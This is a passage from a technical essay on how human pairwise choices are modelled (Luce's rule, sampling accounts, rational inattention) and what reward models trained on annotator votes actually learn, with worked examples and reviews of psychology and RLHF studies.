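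2. The true probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is the logistic function of $\log p^*(x) - \log p^*(y)$, and the predicted one is the logistic function of $r(x) - r(y)$. The logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the two differences must be equal.
3. Rearranging gives $r(x) - \log p^*(x) = r(y) - \log p^*(y)$. This holds for every pair, so $r(x) - \log p^*(x)$ must be the same constant for all options. Taking exponentials turns the constant into a common factor.

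In the three-answer example, the fitted scores might be 5, 4.31 and 3.21. Their exponentials are about 148, 74 and 25, and dividing each by the total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked the result on a simulated rater whose distribution had one narrow hump and one wide one between −10 and 10. They drew 32,768 pairs of points, generated choices between them by Luce's rule and trained a small neural network on the choices. The rescaled exponential of the network's score closely matched both humps.

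Language is much harder to cover. In one text experiment, Dumoulin and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 items and sentences of up to 50 items, which allows about $10^{224}$ sequences, and again used 32,768 comparisons. The theorem describes the lowest possible loss with unlimited data, which ordinary training may not reach. They leave open why so few comparisons steer language models as well as they do. One of their suggestions is that a developer can push a model in the right direction without learning the whole distribution.

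The condition that every pair can come up also matters. If raters only ever compare A with B and C with D, the constant in step 3 could differ between the two groups, and the data would not determine the ratio of A to C. This is harmless when the groups are answers to different questions, since each question has its own distribution. It is a problem if developers only collect comparisons between answers of similar style or length. The theorem also assumes that all the votes come from a single distribution, and in the paper's experiments with two raters who disagreed, the fitted model matched neither.

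The proof also works for noisy utilities. If the votes come from fixed utilities $u$ with Gumbel noise, replacing $\log p^*$ with $u$ shows that the scores equal $u$ plus a constant. So the theorem identifies what the scores mean if Luce's rule describes how raters choose, but gives no reason to believe that the rule does. Dumoulin and colleagues call the correct choice rule "essentially an empirical question" and add that the recovered distribution may not be a good policy.

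### A wider family of choice rules

Because Luce's rule might be wrong, Dumoulin and colleagues extend the result to a family of rules in which probability is only one influence on choice. The probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of $\Omega(A) - \Omega(B)$, where

$$\Omega(x) = f(x)\,\log p(x) + g(x), \qquad f(x) > 0$$

The function $f$ controls how strongly an option's probability affects the choice. The function $g$ adds something unrelated to probability, such as the quality of an answer or a habit of picking whatever looks familiar. Luce's rule is the special case where $f$ is always 1 and $g$ is always 0. Direct preference optimisation corresponds to a different $f$ and $g$.

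The second theorem concerns a language model that learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The developer assumes a rule from this family, treats the language model's probabilities as $p$, and adjusts them until the rule predicts the votes. If the raters follow that rule, with the same $f$ and $g$, the loss is lowest when the language model's distribution $\pi$ equals $p^*$.

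The proof begins as before and gives $\Omega_{p^*}(x) = \Omega_\pi(x) + C$ for some constant $C$. The $g$ terms cancel, leaving $p^*(x) = \pi(x)\,e^{C/f(x)}$. If $C$ were positive, every option would be more probable under $p^*$ than under $\pi$, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. A negative $C$ fails for the same reason, so $C$ is zero.

The developer has to supply $f$ and $g$, however, and can't confirm them from the votes. If $f$ is 1, any distribution $p$ that gives every option some probability can fit the votes perfectly, because $g(x)$ can be chosen to give $\Omega(x)$ whatever value fits. The votes in the three-answer example are consistent with a person who would produce A, B and C equally often but judges them on merit, with $g$ equal to the logarithm of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They are also consistent with a person who produces C most often. Without some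 restriction on $g$, the developer can't learn anything about the distribution from pairwise choices, not even which option is the most probable.

The ordering account has the same weakness, since we can't infer a preference from choice probabilities without an assumption about the noise. Assuming symmetric noise was enough to recover the ranking in that account. In the sampling account, assuming that $f$ and $g$ are each the same for every option also recovers the ranking, but only the ranking.

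### The unidentified exponent

If $g$ is zero and $f$ is a fixed number $\gamma$, a person chooses each of two options with probability proportional to $p^\gamma$. Harrison and colleagues derived this rule from noisy utility, and Sanborn and Griffiths had already used it to describe people who choose more consistently than they would by probability matching. At $\gamma = 1$ the person matches probabilities, and as $\gamma$ grows they come closer to always picking the more probable option.

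The votes in the three-answer example fit every value of $\gamma$. They fix the weights at 6 to 3 to 1, but those weights could be proportional to $p$, its square or its square root. Raising each weight to the power $1/\gamma$ and rescaling the results so they sum to 1 gives the distribution that a given $\gamma$ implies.

| $\gamma$ | A | B | C | Share choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 67% |
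| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 67% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 67% |

A is first, B second and C third in every row. But a system matching the distribution would give A to about 780 of 1,000 users in the first row and 470 in the last. At more extreme values of $\gamma$, it would give A to nearly everyone or give the three answers almost equally often. A developer who wants only the ranking can ignore $\gamma$, but matching the distribution requires a value for $\gamma$ that has to come from somewhere other than the votes. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) builds a training method on this rule and has the developer choose $\gamma$, typically between 0 and 1.

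Asking people to choose among all three answers wouldn't help, because if they also choose in proportion to $p^\gamma$ from larger sets, they will pick A 60% of the time in every row of the table.

Sanborn and Griffiths knew what distribution they had taught in the fish experiments, so they could compare the chains' spread with it. Raising a bell curve to the power $\gamma$ leaves its mean unchanged and divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The excess spread in the chains might mean that $\gamma$ was below 1, or that participants couldn't see the fish heights precisely. In a separate experiment with a wider distribution (standard deviation 3.9 mm), the chains had about the right spread. Sanborn and colleagues take this as a sign of imprecise perception. That would affect narrow distributions most, whereas a low $\gamma$ would widen all distributions by the same proportion.

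For ordinary preferences there is no taught distribution to compare with. Researchers could instead have people write answers unaided and find the $\gamma$ that best reconciles what they write with how they vote. This assumes that people write and choose from the same distribution.

An experiment with GPT-4 gives some reason to doubt that naming and choosing draw on the same distribution. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) had GPT-4 name the colours of objects and choose between pairs of colours in a Markov chain. They compared both sets of results with human data, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. For chocolate, the named colours scored 0.99 and the chain scored 0.85. For strawberry, the scores were 0.80 and 0.93. If naming and choosing drew on a single distribution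 with $\gamma$ equal to 1, the two scores for each object should be about the same. Some of the gap could be sampling error, since each chain had only 500 samples spread over 1,800 cells of colour space, and a different $\gamma$ could also contribute. The result may not hold for people, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with them.

### Long and short texts

When the options are text, it is hard to interpret Luce's weights as the probabilities that a person would write each one. Suppose someone writes long sentences 90% of the time, and there are a thousand possible short sentences and a billion possible long ones, all equally likely within their group. Each short sentence then has a probability of one in 10,000, and each long one has a probability of about one in 1.1 billion. If these probabilities were the weights in Luce's rule, this person would almost always choose a short sentence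 over a long one, even though they write long ones 90% of the time.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect with a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used it as a synthetic annotator that chose between sentences by Luce's rule, according to the probability it assigned to each. It picked a sentence of 20 tokens or fewer over one of 30 or more tokens 97% of the time. This happens because a language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and each extra token makes the product smaller.

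Dumoulin and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, since people have no reason to prefer a short sentence merely because fewer short sentences exist. In real feedback data, people tend to favour longer answers slightly. They propose instead a length-normalised rule that replaces $p(x)$ with $p(x)^{1/|x|}$, where $|x|$ is the number of tokens. This is the typical probability per token (a geometric mean), so length alone no longer counts against a text. Under this rule, the same annotator picked the short sentence over the long one only 5% of the time.

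The length-normalised rule belongs to the wider family, with $f(x) = 1/|x|$, so the second theorem applies and a developer who uses the same rule as the rater can recover the rater's distribution. But $f$ now differs between options, so the text the rater chooses more often may not be the more probable one. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.1 in a two-token text and 0.2 in a four-token text. The rater chooses the longer text 67% of the time, because 0.2 is twice 0.1. However, the shorter text has a probability of 0.01 and the longer one only 0.0016, so a system that matched the rater's distribution would produce the shorter text about six times as often.

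The annotator and the sentences stayed the same, so the change from 97% to 5% came entirely from the assumed choice rule. If we observe only the votes, we have to infer the person's writing habits from them, and we will reach very different conclusions depending on which rule we assume.

### Duplicates

The number of options also matters when some are nearly the same. Suppose we add a fourth answer, A′, a paraphrase of A. Raters are indifferent between the two and choose each over B 67% of the time, so A′ also has a weight of 0.6. The weights now add up to 1.6.

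| Answer | Share before | Share after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 37.5% | first |
| A′ | – | 37.5% | tied first |
| B | 30% | 18.75% | next |
| C | 10% | 6.25% | last |

The ranking of A, B and C is unchanged, but A and B have each lost more than a third of their share. A and A′ express the same message, and its total share has risen from 60% to 75%. With ten wordings of A, it would reach 94%. A system trained to match this distribution would give more weight to a view simply because there are more ways to phrase it.

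People offered all four answers would probably treat A and A′ as one option instead, and pick A 30% of the time, A′ 30%, B 30% and C 10%. Luce's rule doesn't allow this, because the odds of A against B would change from 2:1 when only those two are offered to 1:1 when A′ is present. Sanborn and colleagues note that the rule fits choices between two options well but doesn't seem to extend to larger sets. A reward model trained only on pairs could therefore predict every vote correctly and still give the wrong shares for the full set.

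If A and A′ split the original 60%, as they would if the distribution described what a person writes, each would have a probability of 0.3, the same as B. Luce's rule would then predict that raters choose A over B 50% of the time, down from 67%. It is hard to believe that support for A would fall that much because somebody could have phrased it differently.

The random utility model makes the same mistake about shares if each option has independent noise. The usual fix is to let similar options share their noise, so that whatever makes A look good does the same for A′. Harrison and colleagues suggest a similar correction for their slider, where neighbouring positions show almost the same colour. But a developer who only wants the ranking doesn't need the fix, because A already beats B in the pairwise votes.

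Bad answers can cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose there are a billion strings of gibberish, and raters would choose a good answer over any one of them all but one time in a million. Each string has a millionth of the good answer's weight, but together they have a thousand times its weight, so drawing from the distribution would produce gibberish 99.9% of the time.

A defender of the sampling account could define the distribution over meanings instead of wordings. A and A′ would then count as one option, and the extra phrasing would change nothing. But this requires deciding which answers mean the same thing, and pairwise votes don't contain that information. Raters split evenly between two paraphrases, just as they do between two answers with different meanings that they like equally well.

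## Evidence on why people choose differently each time

Votes on pairs fit the ordering account and the sampling account equally well, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them, such as how people answer when asked the same question again. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews such experiments and reports that when two gambles have similar average payoffs, people who face them a second time reverse their choice on about 25% of trials. Some of these reversals occur because people tend to choose less risky gambles as they repeat a choice, but more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent after researchers allowed for this drift.

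A reversal rate of 25% is compatible with a fairly strong leaning. If somebody picks A with probability $p$ on each occasion, independently, their two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A 25% reversal rate means 75% agreement, which implies they pick their favourite about 85% of the time.

There are three main explanations for the reversals. On the error account, the person has a fixed preference but sometimes misreads an option, miscalculates or presses the wrong key. On the mental sampling account, the person decides using a few things that come to mind, such as memories or possible outcomes, and these differ each time. On the deliberate account, the person wants to vary their answers, perhaps because they are torn and would rather hedge. Economists also consider temporary changes in taste, which mostly lead to the same predictions as error.

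| | Error | Mental sampling | Deliberate variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question after a gap | Answers vary, mostly when the options are close in value | Answers vary, mostly when the samples could favour either option | Answers vary when the person is torn |
| Same question again at once | Same answer, unless the person works it out afresh | Same answer, unless the person draws new samples | Answers still vary |
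| Order of questions | No effect if errors are independent | Recent thoughts and reminders affect the next choice | The person may switch away from their last answer |
| Higher stakes | Fewer errors, if taking more care helps | More samples, so more consistent answers | Variation can continue |

### Asking three times in a row

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) tested these predictions on 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles. The students chose between pairs of lotteries that paid different sums depending on the roll of a four-sided die. In one part of the experiment, each of ten questions came up several times, separated by other questions, and nobody told the students about the repeats. In another part, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. Only one randomly selected round counted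 for payment, so the students couldn't combine payoffs from different lotteries.

When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did so even when the repeats came in a row.

Nearly all the changes were on what Agranov and Ortoleva call hard questions, where each lottery is attractive in its own way. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two (20 tokens were worth a dollar). When the repeats were far apart, 39% of students changed their answer to this question, even though the average payoffs differed by 7.25 tokens. Only 6% changed their answer to another question, where the averages differed by only half a token but one lottery paid at least as much as the other on every face.

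This result is a problem for any theory on which errors become more common as options get closer in value, and depend on nothing else. A defender of the error account could also assume that people notice when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. Changes of taste can explain the result without that assumption, because a person whose attitude to risk varies will still always prefer more money to less.

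The students could also sometimes pay one token to have a computer flip a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire at the end, most of those who had varied their answers to consecutive repeats of a question said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. People can invent reasons afterwards, so their decisions to pay for a coin flip are better evidence than the questionnaire. In a short follow-up with ten times the stakes, half the participants varied their answers across three repeats of a single question, about the same proportion as before.

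Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate variation was the main cause in their data, but they acknowledge that this assumes tastes don't shift between repeats. Someone who drew new mental samples for each repeat would also vary their answers without meaning to. Response times count against this second explanation. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), Agranov and Ortoleva note that the students thought for a long time about the first repeat and hardly at all about the others, as if they had made a plan and were carrying it out. They grant that mistakes and changes of preference also happen. Other economists think that ordinary noise explains much of the apparent taste for mixing.

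The overview also describes German university applicants who had to submit several rankings of universities at once, knowing that only one, chosen at random, would count. Fourteen per cent submitted rankings that contradicted each other, although they had no strategic reason to.

In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), participants could randomise between the two options in every question, and most did so in most questions. According to the 2022 overview, people choosing between a fixed sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing wanted, on average, to mix the two for every sum from $5.30 to $12. If people simply had a utility for each option, they would be indifferent at only one sum.

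A person who wants to mix can still have a fixed preference ordering, but it has to rank mixtures as well as options. For instance, they might rank an even chance of A or B above either one for certain. Their varied answers then contain no mistakes, and an analyst who treated them as noisy evidence of a preference for A or B would miss that the person likes the mixture best.

### Probability matching and small samples

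In a typical probability-matching experiment, people repeatedly guess which of two responses is correct, and one of them is correct on, say, 70% of trials. Many people choose that response on about 70% of trials, although they would be right more often if they always chose it.

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) explains probability matching by supposing that a person imagines a few trials and gives the response that comes up most often. A person who imagines only one trial will match probabilities exactly. This could also explain why people come closer to always giving the better response when the rewards are higher, since they may imagine more trials when more is at stake. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (Sundh, Millroth and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls matching an unavoidable consequence of deciding from small random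 samples of past experience.

Deciding from so few samples can be sensible. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that when samples take time, people may do better by making many quick decisions than fewer careful ones. Suppose drawing a sample takes one unit of time and the rest of the decision takes 20.

| Samples | Chance of giving the more probable response | Chance of being right | Right answers per 1,000 units of time |
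|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 50% | 25.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 27.6 |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 26.7 |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 25.4 |

One sample is best in this case. If the rest of the decision took 100 units, drawing seven would be worthwhile, because each extra sample would add proportionally less to the total time. A person who has just spent several minutes reading two long answers therefore has little reason to stop after one sample.

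On the sampling account of preference, the choice itself is a draw from a distribution. Mental sampling therefore matches that account only if the person uses a single sample. If someone's samples favour A over B two times in three and they go by the majority of three samples, they will choose A 74% of the time. A developer who took 74% as the share of samples favouring A would overestimate it. In the earlier three-answer example, using three samples would have roughly the same effect as raising $\gamma$ from 1 to about 1.5.

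Some probability matching may also be deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview describes an experiment in which people answered each question 20 times and were paid for one of them. A substantial fraction mixed their answers even in probability-matching tasks, where mixing is plainly worse. In another version, people learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted. Mixing then fell significantly in the tasks where it was plainly worse, but not in other tasks. Perhaps some people match because they think of the 20 answers as a set and want it to look like the odds.

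### What comes to mind before a choice

*Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues, 2017) looked for more direct evidence that people consult individual memories. The study first compared two models on existing data from 20 people who had played four virtual slot machines with changing payoffs. In one model, the player keeps a running average of each machine's payoffs. In the other, the player recalls a single past payoff from each machine, usually a recent one. The single-memory model fitted better for all 20 people, and letting the player recall more payoffs didn't improve the fit.

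In a second experiment with 21 people, each play also produced a picture of an everyday object. Occasionally, the researchers showed a picture from an earlier play, on average 39 trials back, and asked whether the player recognised it. If the player had won on that play, they became more likely to choose the machine they had chosen then, and if they had lost, less likely. The effect was about as large as the effect of a reward two or three trials earlier. The reminder contained no new information about the machines, so a player who relied on a running average would have ignored it.

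In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) in effect asked people to report their samples. The 52 participants in the first experiment and 51 in the second saw pairs of gambles with every payoff and its probability written out. They imagined playing each gamble repeatedly and typed the results for two minutes, about 25 per gamble. Then they chose the gamble they would rather play.

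People typed rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough. The line that Spicer and colleagues fitted to the first experiment puts an outcome with a probability of 80% at about 70% of responses, and one with a probability of 1% at about 7%. The size of a payoff made no detectable difference after the researchers accounted for its probability. People also repeated their previous response less often than they would have if each response were an independent draw. In the first experiment, they repeated it 57% of the time, compared with an expected 63%.

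However, the first outcome people typed for each gamble showed no reliable bias. If people normally decide after one or two thoughts, the bias that built up over two minutes may have little effect on everyday choices.

A model that used only the written probabilities predicted 67% of choices in the first experiment and 78% in the second. Adding the outcomes that people typed raised this to 72% and 80%. But participants in the second experiment chose both before and after typing, and they took more risks afterwards. The typing may have changed their preferences by drawing attention to rare, large wins. Spicer and colleagues accept that the sequences may not reflect how people decide when they aren't asked to list outcomes.

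### The Bayesian sampler and its rivals

The Bayesian sampler is mainly a theory of how people judge probabilities. To estimate the chance of an event, a person imagines $N$ cases and counts the number $S$ in which the event happens. The estimate is

$$\frac{S + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ (not the rationality parameter from earlier) represents the person's prior expectations and pulls the estimate away from 0 and 1. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut, and imagines it hitting, would put the chance of a hit at two-thirds if $\beta$ is 1. This is more sensible than concluding from one case that a hit is certain.

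The formula explains why people tend to avoid extreme estimates. With five samples and $\beta = 1$, their average estimate would be 79% for an event with a probability of 90%, and 21% for one with a probability of 10%. According to the theory, people also draw new samples for each question, which explains why their estimates for the parts of an event often don't add up to their estimate for the whole.

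A rival model that relies on error, called probability theory plus noise, can produce the same averages. In this model, people count cases in memory but misread each one with a fixed probability. If they misread one case in seven, their average estimates for the same two events would be 79% and 21%. Zhu and colleagues show that the two models make equivalent average predictions for single events and for combinations with "and" or "or". Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, where the Bayesian sampler fitted average judgments better in two experiments. But which model better fitted the spread of each person's answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed.

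*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to choices, numerical estimates, confidence and response times. In this model, each sample tends to resemble the one before. Someone asked whether a screen showed more than 25 dots might think of 23, then 24, then 24 again, and answer no because these are below 25. The person's estimate and confidence come from the same samples, and drawing more samples takes longer. The starting point also influences the samples that follow, which could explain why a number mentioned in one question affects the answer to the next.

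Some of the best evidence for this model comes from experiments in which people repeat one simple task many times. In one that Sanborn and colleagues review, participants tried to tap a key every three seconds for 1,000 taps. Their errors were correlated over long stretches, and large changes tended to follow large changes. A sampling algorithm that runs several linked chains produces both patterns, while independent noise would produce neither.

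The model fits most of its evidence only qualitatively, in that its predictions go in the right direction. Theories in which errors build up during a calculation, or in which people switch at random between rules of thumb, explain some of the same behaviour. If each of a person's samples stayed close to the previous one, we would expect them to repeat outcomes more often than chance, but Spicer and colleagues found fewer repeats. Much of the support for these models also comes from overlapping groups of researchers who helped propose them.

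*On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) reports an experiment that counts against the simplest sampling theories. Twenty-four people saw a line of 100 dots that represented children in a courtyard. One child had thrown a ball, and its landing place roughly indicated which one. Participants moved a cursor to where they thought the thrower was standing. The dots and the landing place together determine a posterior, which is the probability that the thrower stood at each location given all the evidence.

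Acerbi and colleagues compared many models of how people used this information. They rejected probability matching, in which the person picks a location by drawing once from the posterior, and a model in which the person averages several draws. In the best model, the person slightly misjudges the layout of the dots, occasionally lapses, and works from a noisy posterior. The model doesn't determine whether that noise arises in reasoning or in selecting an action. People might still build a rough posterior out of samples, but their final choice in this task was not a single draw from it.

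### Annotators who judge the same pair twice

There is little direct evidence from people who compare AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants judged pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally called an answer "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), little better than a coin toss. In the other 46 cases, they did so 34 times (74%). The scale also included "about the same", so some participants may have changed to a tie rather than to the other answer.

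If all the pairs were alike, 68% agreement would mean that people chose their favourite 80% of the time. But the figure would also fit a mixture in which people always chose their favourite in 36% of pairs and chose at random in the rest. A third vote on each pair wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because all three votes would agree 52% of the time in either case. All four of four votes would agree 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second, so a developer would need at least four votes per pair, and a great many pairs to detect such a small difference.

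In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotations are coin tosses of this kind, which they call non-attitudes. The term comes from research on political surveys, where the same people often gave unrelated answers to the same question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A. But they point out that random utility models don't distinguish a weak preference from having no preference, or from being swayed by wording and the order of the answers.

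Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that change could be because the removed annotators had different values. The consistency checks also compared answers to similar prompts, not identical ones, so some of the inconsistency may have been a reasonable response to real differences between the prompts.

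*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a stricter design to study choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants took part in up to five sessions and judged six of the pairs more than once, with the positions of the patients and the order of their details shuffled each time. Without the shuffling, a person who always picked the option on the left would look perfectly consistent.

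Some of the psychological experiments apply to annotation better than others. Deliberate variation is probably the least relevant. A student who alternated between lotteries was choosing a mixture of payoffs they might receive, whereas a paid annotator normally judges a pair once and isn't affected by the answer. Spicer and colleagues' result about rare outcomes is also hard to apply, because a person comparing two texts has no list of outcomes and probabilities to imagine. Probability matching requires a response that is sometimes correct and feedback that shows how often. Annotators who check facts at least have a correct answer to find, but they may never learn whether they found it.

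The effect of reminders seems more likely to carry over to annotation. An annotator who has just found a serious mistake in a confident answer might judge the next confident answer more harshly, even if it is right. We can't infer the size of this effect from slot machine experiments, but developers could measure it by shuffling the order in which annotators see the pairs.

The contrast between hard and easy questions is probably the most useful finding for developers. Two AI answers are often good in different ways, for example when one is thorough and the other is quick to read. The students in Agranov and Ortoleva's study were inconsistent about choices like this even when the average payoffs were not especially close, so an annotator's split votes may mean they feel torn, not that the answers are almost equally good. Higher stakes didn't make people more consistent about one such choice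 between lotteries, though they do bring people closer to maximising in probability-matching tasks. Paying annotators for accuracy might therefore make them more consistent about which answer is correct, but help much less when they choose between two good ones.

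## Biased sampling and the reward learned from it

An annotator might pick an answer because it is better, or because it reads like a hundred other answers they have seen. If choices are draws from a distribution, both reasons make an answer more likely to come up. A model of a biased sampler keeps them apart by giving each option $x$ a utility $u(x)$ and a default probability $q(x)$, which is how likely the person would be to pick it if utility made no difference. The person picks $x$ from a set $S$ with probability

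$$P(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{u(x)/T}}{\sum_{x' \in S} q(x')\,e^{u(x')/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly utility affects the person's choices. When $T$ is very low, the person almost always picks the best option, and when it is very high, their choices follow the defaults. If all the defaults are equal, the model is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1/T$.

### Where the rule comes from

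In economics, *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives a rule of this kind for a person who doesn't fully know what each option is worth and can learn more before choosing, but only with effort. The person's best strategy is to choose probabilistically, by a version of the exponential rule that depends on their prior beliefs as well as the true payoffs. The default is how often they expect to pick an option before looking into the particular case, and the temperature is the effort required per unit of information. For example, a rater who has learned that detailed answers are usually better could sensibly lean towards the more detailed one and read just closely enough to catch the obvious exceptions.

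Another derivation starts from the effort of deciding. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes people who trade off expected utility against the cost of processing information. Suppose a person starts from the default distribution $q$ and pays $T$ for every unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence between $q$ and the distribution $p$ they end up choosing from. They want to maximise

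$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x) - T \cdot \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Write $p^*$ for the default-weighted rule and $Z$ for its denominator. Taking logarithms of the rule gives $u(x)/T + \log q(x) = \log p^*(x) + \log Z$, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$T \log Z - T \cdot \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so the default-weighted rule is optimal. Training a language model with a KL penalty uses the same objective, with the model's starting point as the default.

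The two derivations interpret the default differently. In the one where attention takes effort, the default reflects the person's beliefs about which options tend to be good. In the one where deciding takes effort, it could be just habit or whatever comes to mind most easily. A developer who wants to remove the default's influence should care which interpretation applies, because in the first case removing it would also discard what the person has learned.

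### The reward that a developer would learn

When the person chooses between two answers, dividing the top and bottom of the rule by the weight of the chosen answer gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_A - \ell_B)}}, \qquad \ell_x = \frac{u(x)}{T} + \log q(x)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\ell$ as the score. With enough votes, a flexible reward model will therefore learn

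$$r(x) = \frac{u(x)}{T} + \log q(x) + \text{constant}$$

The learned reward is the utility divided by the temperature, plus the logarithm of the default. This is the case of Dumoulin and colleagues' family of choice rules where the probability is the default, $f$ is 1 and $g$ is $u/T$. The derivation assumes that the ratio of two answers' defaults is the same in every comparison. That might not hold if attention takes effort, because the answer a person expects to pick depends on which others are available.

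Suppose the defaults are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, B is better by 1, and the temperature is 1. A then has weight 0.8 and B has weight $0.2 \times e$, or about 0.54, so people choose A with probability 0.8 / 1.34, or about 60%. The learned reward is higher for A by $\log(0.8/0.2) - 1 = 0.39$, even though B is the better answer.

| Temperature | Share choosing A | A's lead in the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
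| 0.5 | 35% | −0.61 |
| 0.72 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.89 |

The ranking is wrong whenever the logarithm of the ratio of the defaults is larger than the utility gap divided by the temperature, so a bias of a given size mainly reverses the order of options whose utilities are close. Here, the logarithm is 1.39, so at a temperature of 1 the majority would favour B if its utility were higher by 1.5.

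In a random utility model with symmetric noise, the majority always chooses the better of two options. Here it isn't guaranteed to, because the default biases every choice in the same direction.

### Annotators' preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a bias of this kind in the data used to train language models. They suspected that annotators favour typical text, meaning text that is familiar, fluent and predictable. Psychologists have found that people like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process.

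To measure typicality, *Verbalized Sampling* uses a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had any training on human preferences. For any one question, it models the reward for answer $y$ as

$$r(y) = v(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

where $v(y)$ is the true value of the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives to it. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the question, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same question. This is the reward of a biased sampler whose default is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is zero, typicality has no effect, and if it is 1, the default is the base model's own distribution.

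The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model (Llama 3.1 405B) and 0.65 with another (GLM 4.5), each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

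This bias is much milder than the one in the example. The defaults would favour one of two equally correct answers by four to one only if that answer were nearly four standard deviations more typical than the other.

The effect may not all be bias. The test treats correctness as the true value of an answer, but an answer can also be better because it is clearer or better organised. Clear writing might well be more probable under a base model than muddled writing, in which case some of the estimated $\alpha$ reflects real merit. Researchers could test this by rewriting the same answer in more and less familiar wording and comparing the ratings. Familiar wording is probably a merit in safety instructions but not in a poem, so they would still have to decide whether it is a merit in the answers they are testing.

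The estimate also differs from the formula in measuring typicality by the average log-probability per token, rather than the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. Using the average avoids the penalty on long answers that Dumoulin and colleagues found, but it means we can't use 0.57 as $\alpha$ in the formula.

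A second test covered more data but had weaker controls. It used 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and measured how often a base model gave the annotators' preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. Across five base models, the figure ranged from 52% to 62%, where 50% would be chance. The lowest figures were for a dataset of summaries judged by people, and the very lowest, 51.6%, is within the margin of error of chance. GPT-4 had labelled one of the other datasets, so that part of the test provides little evidence of human bias. The pairs also weren't matched for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better.

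If the bias is real, a better reward model won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve a bias towards conventional answers, because the bias is part of what the votes express. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bias is also a major reason language models lose variety after training.

### Why behaviour doesn't separate values from bias

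In the example, we knew the defaults and the utilities. A developer sees only that 60% of people choose A. At a temperature of 1, each of these combinations would produce that result:

| Default for A | Default for B | Better answer | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | A | 1.77 |
| 50% | 50% | A | 0.39 |
| 80% | 20% | B | 1.00 |
| 95% | 5% | B | 2.56 |

The form of the choice probabilities doesn't show whether people have limited attention either. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show that, for a fixed set of prior beliefs, a model of limited attention can reproduce the choices of any random utility model with additive noise if the cost of information takes a suitable form.

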